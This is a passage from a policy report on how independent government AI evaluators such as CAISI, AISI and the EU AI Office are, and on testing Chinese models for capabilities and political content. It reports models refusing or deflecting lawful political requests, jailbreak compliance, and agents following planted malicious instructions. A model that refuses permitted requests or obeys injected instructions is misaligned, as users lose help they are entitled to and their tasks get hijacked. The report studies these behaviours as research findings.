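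Actual independence is harder to judge because it depends on what people do. The best evidence is whether the body published findings that embarrassed the government and whether its head then kept the job. Early departures, unexplained delays and fear among the staff are also informative. ABC News reported that the two former officials who told the Associated Press about CAISI's new reporting line asked for anonymity to protect people still working there.

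Formal independence and actual independence often do not go together. In a 2007 comparison of western European regulators, the political scientist Martino Maggetti found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Hungary's Fiscal Council lost its money and staff despite strong formal protection. AISI has almost no formal protection, yet there is no public sign that ministers have changed its findings. That record is only mildly reassuring, because AISI mostly tests the products of foreign companies. Nobody knows what would happen if one of its reports threatened an investment that a minister wanted.

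None of the three main Western bodies has much formal independence.

| | CAISI | AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Announcement by the commerce secretary in 2025; no act of Congress | Government decision in 2023; no act of Parliament | European Commission decision of January 2024; its powers come from the AI Act |
| Who appoints the head | Commerce Department | DSIT, under civil service rules | European Commission |
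| Who can dismiss the head | Commerce Department and, in practice, the White House | DSIT, under civil service rules | European Commission, under EU staff rules |
| To whom the body reports | NIST's director and the commerce secretary; informally also a White House office, according to ABC News | DSIT's senior officials and ministers | The Commission's digital department and the responsible commissioner |
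| Does it also take enforcement decisions? | No, but another bureau in its department does | No | Yes, as part of the Commission, which adopts the formal decisions |

The EU AI Office combines testing and enforcement most fully. Officials who evaluate a model there may also prepare the case for a fine or a recall. A developer can't easily ignore these officials, but it has a strong incentive to show them as little as the law allows. The AI Act partly compensates for this with a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the office a formal alert if they suspect a model poses a serious risk in the EU.

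In the United States, CAISI tests models and a separate office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, can restrict them, but both answer to the commerce secretary. If the bureau blocked a model and CAISI then found it no more dangerous than competing models, the secretary would be responsible for both the decision and the finding that undermined it.

### CAISI's leaders in 2026

The first change came in April, when the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. He was gone after four days. The department said it had changed its mind. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through the entry process when officials picked someone else, and that one official thanked him for his willingness to serve. The Washington Post, as cited by the government technology news site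 MeriTalk, reported instead that Burns had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Hill also reported that the White House had pushed him out over his ties to the company, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

The second account is more convincing because several outlets reported it and the administration was openly fighting with Anthropic at the time. Burns's recent work for a developer could have been a legitimate concern, but officials could have addressed it by keeping Burns out of tests of Anthropic's models. If the reports are right, political loyalty helped decide who could run the center.

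His replacement, Chris Fall, had a conventional background for the job. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government, according to MeriTalk. He resigned on 20 July, about three months after his appointment. Quartz (2026) reported that the department gave no reason. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the search for a successor had been under way for weeks.

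The department promised to name a new director in the coming weeks but had not done so as of 8 November. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was doing both jobs. The Senate confirmed Raman, a former engineering dean, in May, and he had run NIST for less than three weeks when Fall resigned.

News broke in November that officials had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that someone might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Supporters hoped it would bring the center more prominence and money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

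Both readings have some merit. CAISI had little influence when it was further from the White House. Transformer reported that Fall was briefed on Anthropic's models and that his office seems to have tested one of them days before the government forced that model offline in June, apparently with little effect on the decision. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Amazon raised its concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. An evaluator that reports to the White House might at least have access to the people who make these decisions.

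Closeness to a political leader does not necessarily discredit an evaluator. Leung works for both AISI and the British prime minister, and observers mostly treat this as a sign of AISI's standing. CAISI's position is weaker because it has lost two directors in quick succession and has stopped publishing its assessments. No one has reported that the White House changed a finding, but a change would be hard to detect because an informal reporting line leaves no record of who saw a result, when they saw it or what they asked for. A written rule that the White House receives finished reports at the same time as the commerce secretary would give CAISI most of the influence that comes from White House access, with less risk of interference in its findings.

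### Separating the assessor from the decision-maker

Governments have faced this problem before with aircraft and food, and in both fields they eventually gave fact-finding to a body that could not act on what it found. One reason is that officials who have made a decision tend to read later evidence in its favour. Another is that companies speak more freely to an investigator who can't fine them.

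The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, was part of the Department of Transportation when it opened in 1967. The law already required it to reach its conclusions independently of the transportation secretary, but it relied on the department for money and administrative support. The department also included the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, so an accident investigation could expose a mistake by the department that funded the Board.

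In June 1972 the rear cargo door of a DC-10 airliner blew out over Windsor, Ontario, but the crew managed to land. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The Federal Aviation Administration could have ordered airlines to make them, but it accepted the manufacturer's promise to fix the door voluntarily. In March 1974 an improperly fixed cargo door blew out on another DC-10 near Paris, and the plane crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

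Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act at the end of that year, and the Board left the department in 1975. Congress declared in the act that an agency could do this work properly only if it was "totally separate and independent from any other department". The Board has five members, no more than three of them from the same party. It still cannot order anyone to do anything, but the transportation secretary must answer each of its recommendations in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The law also keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for manufacturers to help with an investigation.

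The EU built the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) on similar lines in 2002, after the BSE (mad cow disease) crisis had destroyed much of the public's trust in official food advice. EFSA's scientists assess the risk of a pesticide, an additive or a genetically modified crop. The Commission and the member states then decide whether to allow it, and may consider costs, public opinion and other non-scientific factors. EFSA's management board appoints its executive director for a renewable five-year term and can dismiss the director by majority vote.

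This division makes it clearer who is responsible for a decision. If ministers ban a product that EFSA considers safe, they can't claim that the scientists demanded it, so they have to defend the ban on other grounds. An AI evaluator could have the same effect. If it published a finding that a model was no more dangerous than its competitors, officials who blocked the model anyway would have to explain why.

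An evaluator that is independent of government can still have close ties to industry. In 2012 the chair of the European Food Safety Authority's management board resigned to take a job at an institute funded by food companies. AI evaluators are at least as exposed to industry ties because they draw on a small pool of specialists.

### Whether anyone listens to an adviser

The obvious objection to a purely advisory body is that officials can ignore it. In the DC-10 case, the Board identified the problem almost two years before the Paris crash but could not make the FAA act. Such delays continued after the Board left the department. It began recommending automatic braking systems for trains around 1970, but Congress did not require them until 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people. Railways finished installing them in 2020.

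EFSA's record is also mixed. In January 2013 it found that three common insecticides endangered bees, and the Commission restricted them within months. But in 2005 EFSA had given a favourable opinion on growing 1507, a type of genetically modified maize, and the Commission still had not settled the matter in 2013, when an EU court ruled that it had unlawfully failed to act.

Both bodies still have some influence. The NTSB says regulators and companies have adopted more than 80 percent of its recommendations, although it does the counting itself and can word a recommendation so that others are likely to accept it. Both bodies publish their conclusions and can expect a reasoned reply. The transportation secretary has to answer the Board, and EU law requires the Commission to explain any draft decision on genetically modified food that departs from EFSA's opinion. Companies also can't sell genetically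 modified food in the EU until EFSA has assessed it.

CAISI has none of these advantages. It can't currently publish its assessments, no official has to reply to them, and the government can restrict a model without asking for one. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, it did not name CAISI among the agencies involved, according to PYMNTS. The neglect of CAISI is therefore weak evidence about advisory bodies in general. Requiring officials to obtain its assessment and explain any departure from it would make CAISI harder to ignore without giving it the power to block a model.

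The comparison is limited because a plane crash creates public pressure that a worrying test score doesn't. Investigators also usually have months to work, while the June order allows at most 30 days for testing a new model. If officials have to act within hours, they will probably do so before explaining why.

### Bills to write CAISI into law or move it

A commerce secretary created CAISI by announcement, and a later one could abolish it the same way. Members of Congress have been trying to change this for two years. In September 2024 the House science committee approved a bill to establish a center for evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press, but the bill did not become law. The current bill, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISI under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, Roll Call reported.

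Transformer argued that writing the center into law would help protect it from a hostile administration and attract more talented staff. Both benefits are plausible, since few people want to move to Washington for a job that might disappear. But a law that only established the center would not have prevented the damage done in 2026, when officials replaced its director and stopped its publications without threatening its existence.

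The House Science Committee's draft bill (2026) describes a study that would assess whether to transfer the center to an agency of the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency there. The study would also recommend what further powers the center should have. The wording "If the Secretary conducts the study" suggests that the secretary could decline to conduct it.

The broader Great American AI Act would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. It would also have CAISI license private auditors, whom the largest developers would have to hire. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the requirement would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CAISI would then be closer to a regulator, and companies would have more reason to be careful about what they told it.

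Some lawmakers have considered placing the evaluator outside the Commerce Department because Commerce's mission of promoting growth may conflict with safety, according to Transformer. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets. The State Department has expertise in diplomacy, and the War Department in how armed forces might use AI. But the War Department would be an awkward choice because an evaluator there would be testing the models of Anthropic, a company its secretary has publicly attacked. In February 2026 the department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute, and a federal judge found the label unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center. Energy looks better suited to the technical work, but the president can also dismiss its secretary at will.

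### What Congress can still protect after Trump v. Slaughter

For 90 years, Congress protected the heads of many agencies by allowing the president to dismiss them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling what remained of the 1935 decision.

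The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, all of which the majority considered executive power. Chief Justice John Roberts also argued that voters know whom to blame when one person is in charge. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that protection from dismissal had ever produced neutral experts. He called the word "independent" "always a bit of a misnomer", in a passage quoted by the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, predicted "chaos" for courts and agencies trying to work out who was still protected.

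The ruling doesn't affect CAISI's director, who already had no such protection, but it does affect what kind of agency Congress could create. A new AI agency that could order tests, license models or fine developers would be much like the FTC, and the president could probably dismiss its leaders at will. Even the NTSB's position is uncertain. Its members have the same kind of protection by law, but President Trump removed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

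A body that only tests and reports may have a better chance. The Court declined to define the limits of executive power, but it noted that not every office has such power and cited an older case that set apart powers "of an investigative and informative nature". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) adds that the justices did not settle the position of "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. Earlier cases allowed Congress to protect some of them if they had limited duties and made no policy. A CAISI director who ran voluntary tests might fit that description, while one who licensed auditors would fit it less well.

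This is only an inference from a short passage, and CAISI's place in an executive department counts against it. But if it is correct, the United States now has a legal reason, in addition to the practical ones, to keep testing separate from enforcement. Congress would also face a dilemma, because giving an evaluator powers that make it hard to ignore would make its head easier to dismiss.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require the Senate's consent for more appointments, or set a minimum number of members before a board can act. Requiring consent would give senators a say in appointments but not removals, and it can leave a post empty, as it has at CISA. A minimum membership rule can stop an agency from acting. After the president removed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had too few members to decide cases for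 most of that year.

Congress could also put an evaluator in the legislative branch. The Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) works for Congress, and its head serves a 15-year term that only Congress can cut short. An evaluator there would be much safer from the president, but it would have more trouble obtaining classified information and would depend on Congress instead. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by ending its funding.

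Britain has more freedom because Parliament can protect an official however it likes. The chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss the chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's economic forecasts. Parliament could give AISI's director the same protection. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in 2024 that he intended to make the institute a separate body by law, but it remains part of his former department.

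## Deciding what to test: dangerous abilities or political content

Even an evaluator with a secure budget and a protected director can become a tool of censorship if it tests for the wrong things. A capability test measures whether a model can help with a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer, while a content test measures which opinions, facts or narratives the model expresses. In both, evaluators give a model questions and mark its answers, so the same staff could run either.

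A test of dangerous abilities can check whether an attack program gets into a practice network, and the result doesn't depend on who is in power. A test of political content requires someone to decide in advance what the model should say. If that person works for the government, a bad score may only mean that the model's answers differ from the government's views, and a restriction based on that score would penalize the difference.

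### Chemistry, elections and extremism

Chemistry seems like the easy case when deciding what to test, because the harm is physical. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically got half of the questions right. The best got about 67 percent. Models often recognised that a question was risky and answered it anyway.

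DualChem tests capability even though its answers are only text, because the correct way to make a compound doesn't depend on politics. But a high score also shows that a model is good at chemistry, which is what students and drug companies want. Anyone using the score to justify a restriction would first have to decide how much harmful help outweighs the useful help. According to Scale's head of policy, the government chose chemistry as the subject. That seems harmless here, but it means officials can steer the testing even when a private company develops the questions.

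Election falsehoods are a harder case. An evaluator could ask a model when the polls close and check the answer. It could also measure how much the model helps someone run hundreds of accounts posing as voters, which is a capability test. But to grade the model's answer on whether the last election was fair, the evaluator would have to settle a political argument in which its own government may have a stake.

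A good score on falsehoods can also be misleading. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how readily models go along with claims used in propaganda campaigns. It found that Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones, which could mean that they were better at recognising harm. To test this, the researchers added 50 factual claims critical of the Chinese government, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Ten of the 19 models treated these claims much like any other political topic, but censorship explained part of the apparent caution of two Chinese developers' models.

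Extremist material raises the same problem. Testing whether a model can help plan a bombing is a capability test, but testing whether it describes a banned group too sympathetically is a content test, and some governments call peaceful opponents extremists. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) suggests distinguishing safety refusals from political ones by removing the political details from a request and asking again. If the model now helps, the political details probably caused the refusal.

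### China's registration and testing rules

In China, a company must go through content tests before it can offer a chatbot to the public. The government's Interim Measures of 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, as Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. The Cyberspace Administration enforces these rules partly through a security assessment and registration required before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed registration, according to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia.

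The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and developed from a 2024 technical document, TC260-003. The drafters included state research institutes, one of them belonging to the Ministry of Public Security, and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The "T" in the number means the standard is recommended, but it is meant to support registration, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble registering.

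The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight violations of socialist values, including subversion, separatism, harming the national image, terrorism, obscenity and "false and harmful information"
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or age
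- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy
- two failures that matter in sensitive services such as medicine, namely seriously inaccurate and unhelpful answers.

The list does not explicitly include cyberattacks or chemical or biological weapons, though an official could probably fit them under "endangering national security". It also mixes things that many democracies regulate, such as defamation, with criticism of the state.

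To test for these risks, a company needs three banks of questions. The main bank must have at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. The second must have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The third must have at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". Companies must update all three banks at least once a month. They must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week.

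| Test | Minimum number of questions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks, judged by people | 1,000 | at least 90% |
| Answers free of the 31 risks, judged by software | 1,000 | at least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | at most 5% refused |

Companies build the question banks and test their own models, and regulators and outside testers can use the same methods to check the models. The Cyberspace Administration has also sent specialised teams to audit models, focusing strongly on politically sensitive questions, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis that Pan and Xu quote. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the agency reported that companies had improved their blocking of political and pornographic content. Companies that break the rules can face penalties under China's cybersecurity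 and data laws.

It is uncertain how strictly companies follow the standard. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated it, doubts that companies rushing to release new models will follow all of its guidelines.

### An example on the standard's own numbers

Suppose a company asks its chatbot 1,000 questions from the main bank. Reviewers find one of the 31 risks in 70 of the answers, so 93 percent are clean, and the software check gives 92 percent. Both results pass. The chatbot also refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, above the minimum of 285. But it refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer, and the limit is 15 questions. The model fails because it has to meet every threshold.

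The company must get the chatbot to answer at least nine more of those questions. Many concern China's political system or history, and a frank answer might count as harming the national image, so the safest solution is to train the chatbot to give the official account. The limit on refusals therefore rewards companies whose chatbots repeat propaganda instead of declining to answer, even though it appears to protect users.

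A chatbot could pass the refusal test while answering every question about subversion. In the smallest permitted bank of questions to refuse, only 20 of 500 need to be about subversion, so a random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. A chatbot that answered those 12 and refused the other 288 would pass with 96 percent. The Cyberspace Administration seems very unlikely to register such a model. The pass marks are therefore a weaker guide to a company's chances of registration than they seem, because officials can care much more about some failures than others.

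### What researchers have found in Chinese models

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five others, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models' refusal rates ranged from 10 percent for ChatGLM to 60 percent for BaiChuan, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent. None of the other models refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models' general ability can't explain all of it. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the four, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. That is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but one early model can't prove it, and Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish a cause.

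A later experiment shows more clearly what sets off a refusal. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. In English, four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of the same requests set in a foreign democracy, and 28.5 percent of those set in invented cities. Kimi, for example, explained how to organise a petition in a Canadian city but refused to for Chinese cities.

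Models refused 60 percent of requests to organise people, compared with 33 percent of requests to express an opinion. The Chinese models even refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors worry more about collective action than about criticism.

The same study is less conclusive about whether Chinese models as a group are unusually cautious about politics. When Liu and colleagues compared four Chinese and four American models on harmful requests, the difference between the groups was larger for political requests, but it wasn't statistically significant and disappeared when they left out two American models. The American models also refused 23 percent of the peaceful requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. Eight models are too few to say much about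 either country's industry, though the tests do show how each model behaves.

In 2026 researchers increasingly found Chinese models steering users away from a subject instead of openly refusing to discuss it. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) examined models that interpret images. Two older Chinese models refused 9 and 11 percent of prompts, while the newest, GLM-4.6V-Flash, refused 0.1 percent, less than any of the non-Chinese models. These three models come from different developers, so they are weak evidence of a trend, but the standard's limit on refusals would encourage such a change.

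A model's answer can also depend on the language of the question. In the study by Liu and colleagues, Chinese models deflected 23 percent of political requests in Chinese and 2 percent in English, for instance by directing the user to official channels. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the user when asked the same questions in Chinese. One of them, GLM-Z1, gave detailed and accurate answers about Tiananmen in English but refused in Chinese. CEPA, an American think tank, describes an audit in which DeepSeek answered questions about the war in Ukraine fairly accurately in English and Ukrainian but sometimes repeated the Kremlin's talking points in Russian.

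A content test may also measure the wrong thing if the developer filters answers outside the model. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested Kimi K2.6 on ordinary questions about companies' annual reports. The developer's own service refused 20 of them, including eight about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. The same model answered all 20 when run by another provider. An evaluator that tested only the developer's service would have attributed the refusals to the model, when they came from a filter that other users could avoid.

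### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The US government has run content tests too, but only as part of broader evaluations. President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Most of the benchmarks measured ability, cost or security. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

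The content test checked whether models repeated narratives of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). It used 190 open-ended questions in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the American models. NIST's announcement gives only this ratio, so the rates could be 4 percent and 1 percent, or 80 percent and 20 percent.

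The finding is believable, since academic researchers using other methods also found political censorship in DeepSeek's models. The choice of test is more open to criticism. CAISI gave the American models the same questions, which was fair, but those questions tested for only one government's narratives. CAISI didn't check any model for claims that the US government would like people to believe. Commerce Secretary Lutnick then used the evaluation to promote American products, saying it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

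CAISI refined the test for its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, reports a "CCP alignment score", the average share of the party's talking points that a model's answers to relevant questions match. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded the set of questions since September, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. But a separate figure for each language is more useful to a buyer than a single ratio.

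The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 included no test of political content. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones, while DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, even though a secretary promoting American AI was unlikely to welcome that finding.

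NIST didn't explain why the measure of party narratives was missing. CAISI may have decided to concentrate on capabilities, or it may have left the measure out only that once. People who want to ban government purchases of Chinese models can cite CAISI's evaluations with or without that measure.

### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump went further on government purchasing in July 2025, when he signed an executive order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers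 unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

The order gives examples of the behaviour it is meant to stop. One model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, and another celebrated the achievements of people of other races but refused to celebrate those of white people. Many people who dislike the order would agree that these were faults. The order is more political when it claims that DEI, in which it includes ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, "poses an existential threat to reliable AI". It gives no examples of dogma from the political right.

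In December 2025, the White House budget office, OMB, explained how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It tells agencies to collect documents from the seller, including the rules for acceptable use and a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores. Agencies must also give users a way to complain about biased answers. An agency that needs more assurance can ask for the developer's own bias tests or for details of any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. If the seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and the order would make the seller pay for removing the model.

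The guidance doesn't set any questions or pass marks. It doesn't apply to national security systems, rules for private use of AI, or general testing methods of the kind that CAISI develops, so it doesn't give CAISI the job of judging ideology. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Agencies spent much of 2026 putting the principles into contracts. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions in May, and the Pentagon followed in October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause for AI. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir criticised the draft in August, and its "unbiased AI principles" were among the main complaints (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The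 agency made some of the changes industry groups requested, and the new language took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

| | China's rules | The "woke AI" order | CAISI's tests of Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those in public services that could influence opinion | Language models bought by federal agencies | Chinese models that CAISI selects, with American ones for comparison |
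| Who judges | The company, then the Cyberspace Administration | The agency buying the model | CAISI |
| What can follow from a bad result | No public launch, or penalties | Loss of the contract and a bill for removing the model | No direct legal effect |

The legal differences are large. An American company can ignore the order, give up its federal contracts and go on selling the same model to everyone else, while a company in China can't legally offer an unregistered chatbot to the public. Under the order, officials should be slow to regulate how commercial AI models work. The order also lets a developer meet the neutrality principle by disclosing the instructions and other documents that shape the model's answers, and China's rules have no comparable option.

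Critics can still point out that in both countries, the government names kinds of political content a model should avoid, and officials decide what counts. A developer that wants to keep a valuable contract may avoid any answer that could annoy an official, much as a Chinese developer does to keep its registration. If it sells the same model to all its customers, the public gets the cautious version too. The guidance reduces this danger by mentioning controls that let an agency adjust its own copy of a model, but adjusting each copy takes work. Without a pass mark, companies also have no fixed standard to meet, and more depends on an official's judgment.

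The government has good reasons to care whether the tools it buys are accurate. An agency that uses a model to summarise medical research needs it to be truthful, and any customer may refuse a product it dislikes. The order would be easier to defend if it described neutrality without singling out one side's ideas. Courts would have to decide whether the Constitution limits what the government can demand of a model's answers.

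### Safeguards in the choice of tests

The most useful safeguard is a written list, preferably set in law, of the harms an evaluator may test for, so that officials can't quietly add political ones. Most of the dangers named in CAISI's instructions are specific enough, but "malign foreign influence" could cover both a backdoor and an opinion about Taiwan. Narrower wording, such as "hidden functions that serve a foreign government", would still allow security testing but exclude opinions.

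Narrowing the remit would have drawbacks, because CAISI's measure of party narratives gave buyers information they might want, and a government has a legitimate interest in foreign propaganda. But the academic studies of Chinese models show that people outside government can supply much of this information. When Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House in June 2026 to let CAISI keep publishing, he praised its work on the abilities and security flaws of Chinese models and didn't mention their political views (Office of Senator Budd (2026)).

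If a government evaluator does test political content, it should copy the design Liu and colleagues used. They measured whether a model treated the same request differently when only the country changed, so they didn't need to decide which political opinions were correct. An American evaluator could ask for a leaflet criticising a Democratic president and then for one criticising a Republican. A large difference would show bias whatever the evaluator's own politics. The method would miss a model that made equally false claims about everyone, but it leaves officials much less room to decide which answers are correct.

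An evaluator should also publish its methods, though not all of its questions. Developers can train a model on questions they have seen, which makes its scores meaningless, and Scale keeps DualChem's data private for that reason. The evaluator can still publish the subjects, some sample questions, the marking rules and any pass mark. It can also commit to a set of tests in advance, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The White House order of June 2026 instead requires tests of cyber ability to be classified. According to Budd's letter, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Some secrecy is reasonable for tests that involve real attack methods, but a company whose model does badly may be unable to check whether the test was any good.

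Outside reviewers can check the questions that stay secret. For a chemistry test, chemists with security clearances could check that the questions measure dangerous help and not ordinary knowledge. A test of political content would also need reviewers from different parties, because reviewers who share the same views may not notice a slanted question. All reviewers should see the questions before testing starts and be free to publish their objections.

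An evaluator should test domestic and foreign models in the same way, because American models refuse political requests too, not only Chinese ones. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, asked ten models, most of them American, to write leaflets and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of requests about countries with permissive ones. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, refused to write a leaflet against the king of Thailand and cited laws against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. The Board couldn't determine what caused the difference in refusal rates.

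Chinese state media have also left traces in American models. Fortune (2026) described a study in *Nature* that found several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from this material at rates of 3 to nearly 10 percent. An evaluator that tested only Chinese models for Chinese propaganda would miss this.

Treating domestic and foreign models equally is simple in capability tests, and CAISI already runs the same benchmarks on American and Chinese models. Doing the same in content tests creates a new danger, because the government would be scoring the politics of models made by its own country's companies, over which it has far more power than over foreign ones. It would be safer to leave content tests to universities and groups such as the Oversight Board, which can publish embarrassing scores without having the power to take a model off the market.

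## Deciding which results to publish

Officials who decide after testing which results to release can give the public a distorted picture, even if the tests were fair and well run. Suppose an evaluator tests five American and five Chinese models and finds serious problems in two from each country. If it publishes only the reports on Chinese models, readers will see two models with serious problems, both Chinese, even if every report is accurate. They won't know anything is missing unless they know that the evaluator tested ten models.

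CAISI's record in 2026 is uncomfortably close to this example. In June, officials told it to stop publishing reports on models. All the reports it has listed since then are about Chinese models.

### What outsiders can do with a published result

Publishing a result lets other people check it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a claim by the Chinese company Z.ai that its new model was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 in coding ability. On a software test that CAISI wrote, the model did much worse than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI published its scores, its settings and the wording of a prompt without which the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. Z.ai or a university could therefore repeat much of the work and dispute the results.

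Publishing scores also lets outsiders compare reports and ask about differences. In that assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, give or take 0.9, on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published six days later, reported 24 percent for the same model on the same benchmark and did not explain the difference. Different settings may be responsible, and neither report's conclusions depend on it.

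Published results also help people judge a restriction. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes scores for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of one of the models that the US government suspended in June. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on a set of hacking puzzles, but the difference may have been due to chance. People could use these scores to start assessing whether it made sense to single out Anthropic. However, the scores measure ability with some safeguards switched off, and CAISI did not release them until weeks after the government had acted.

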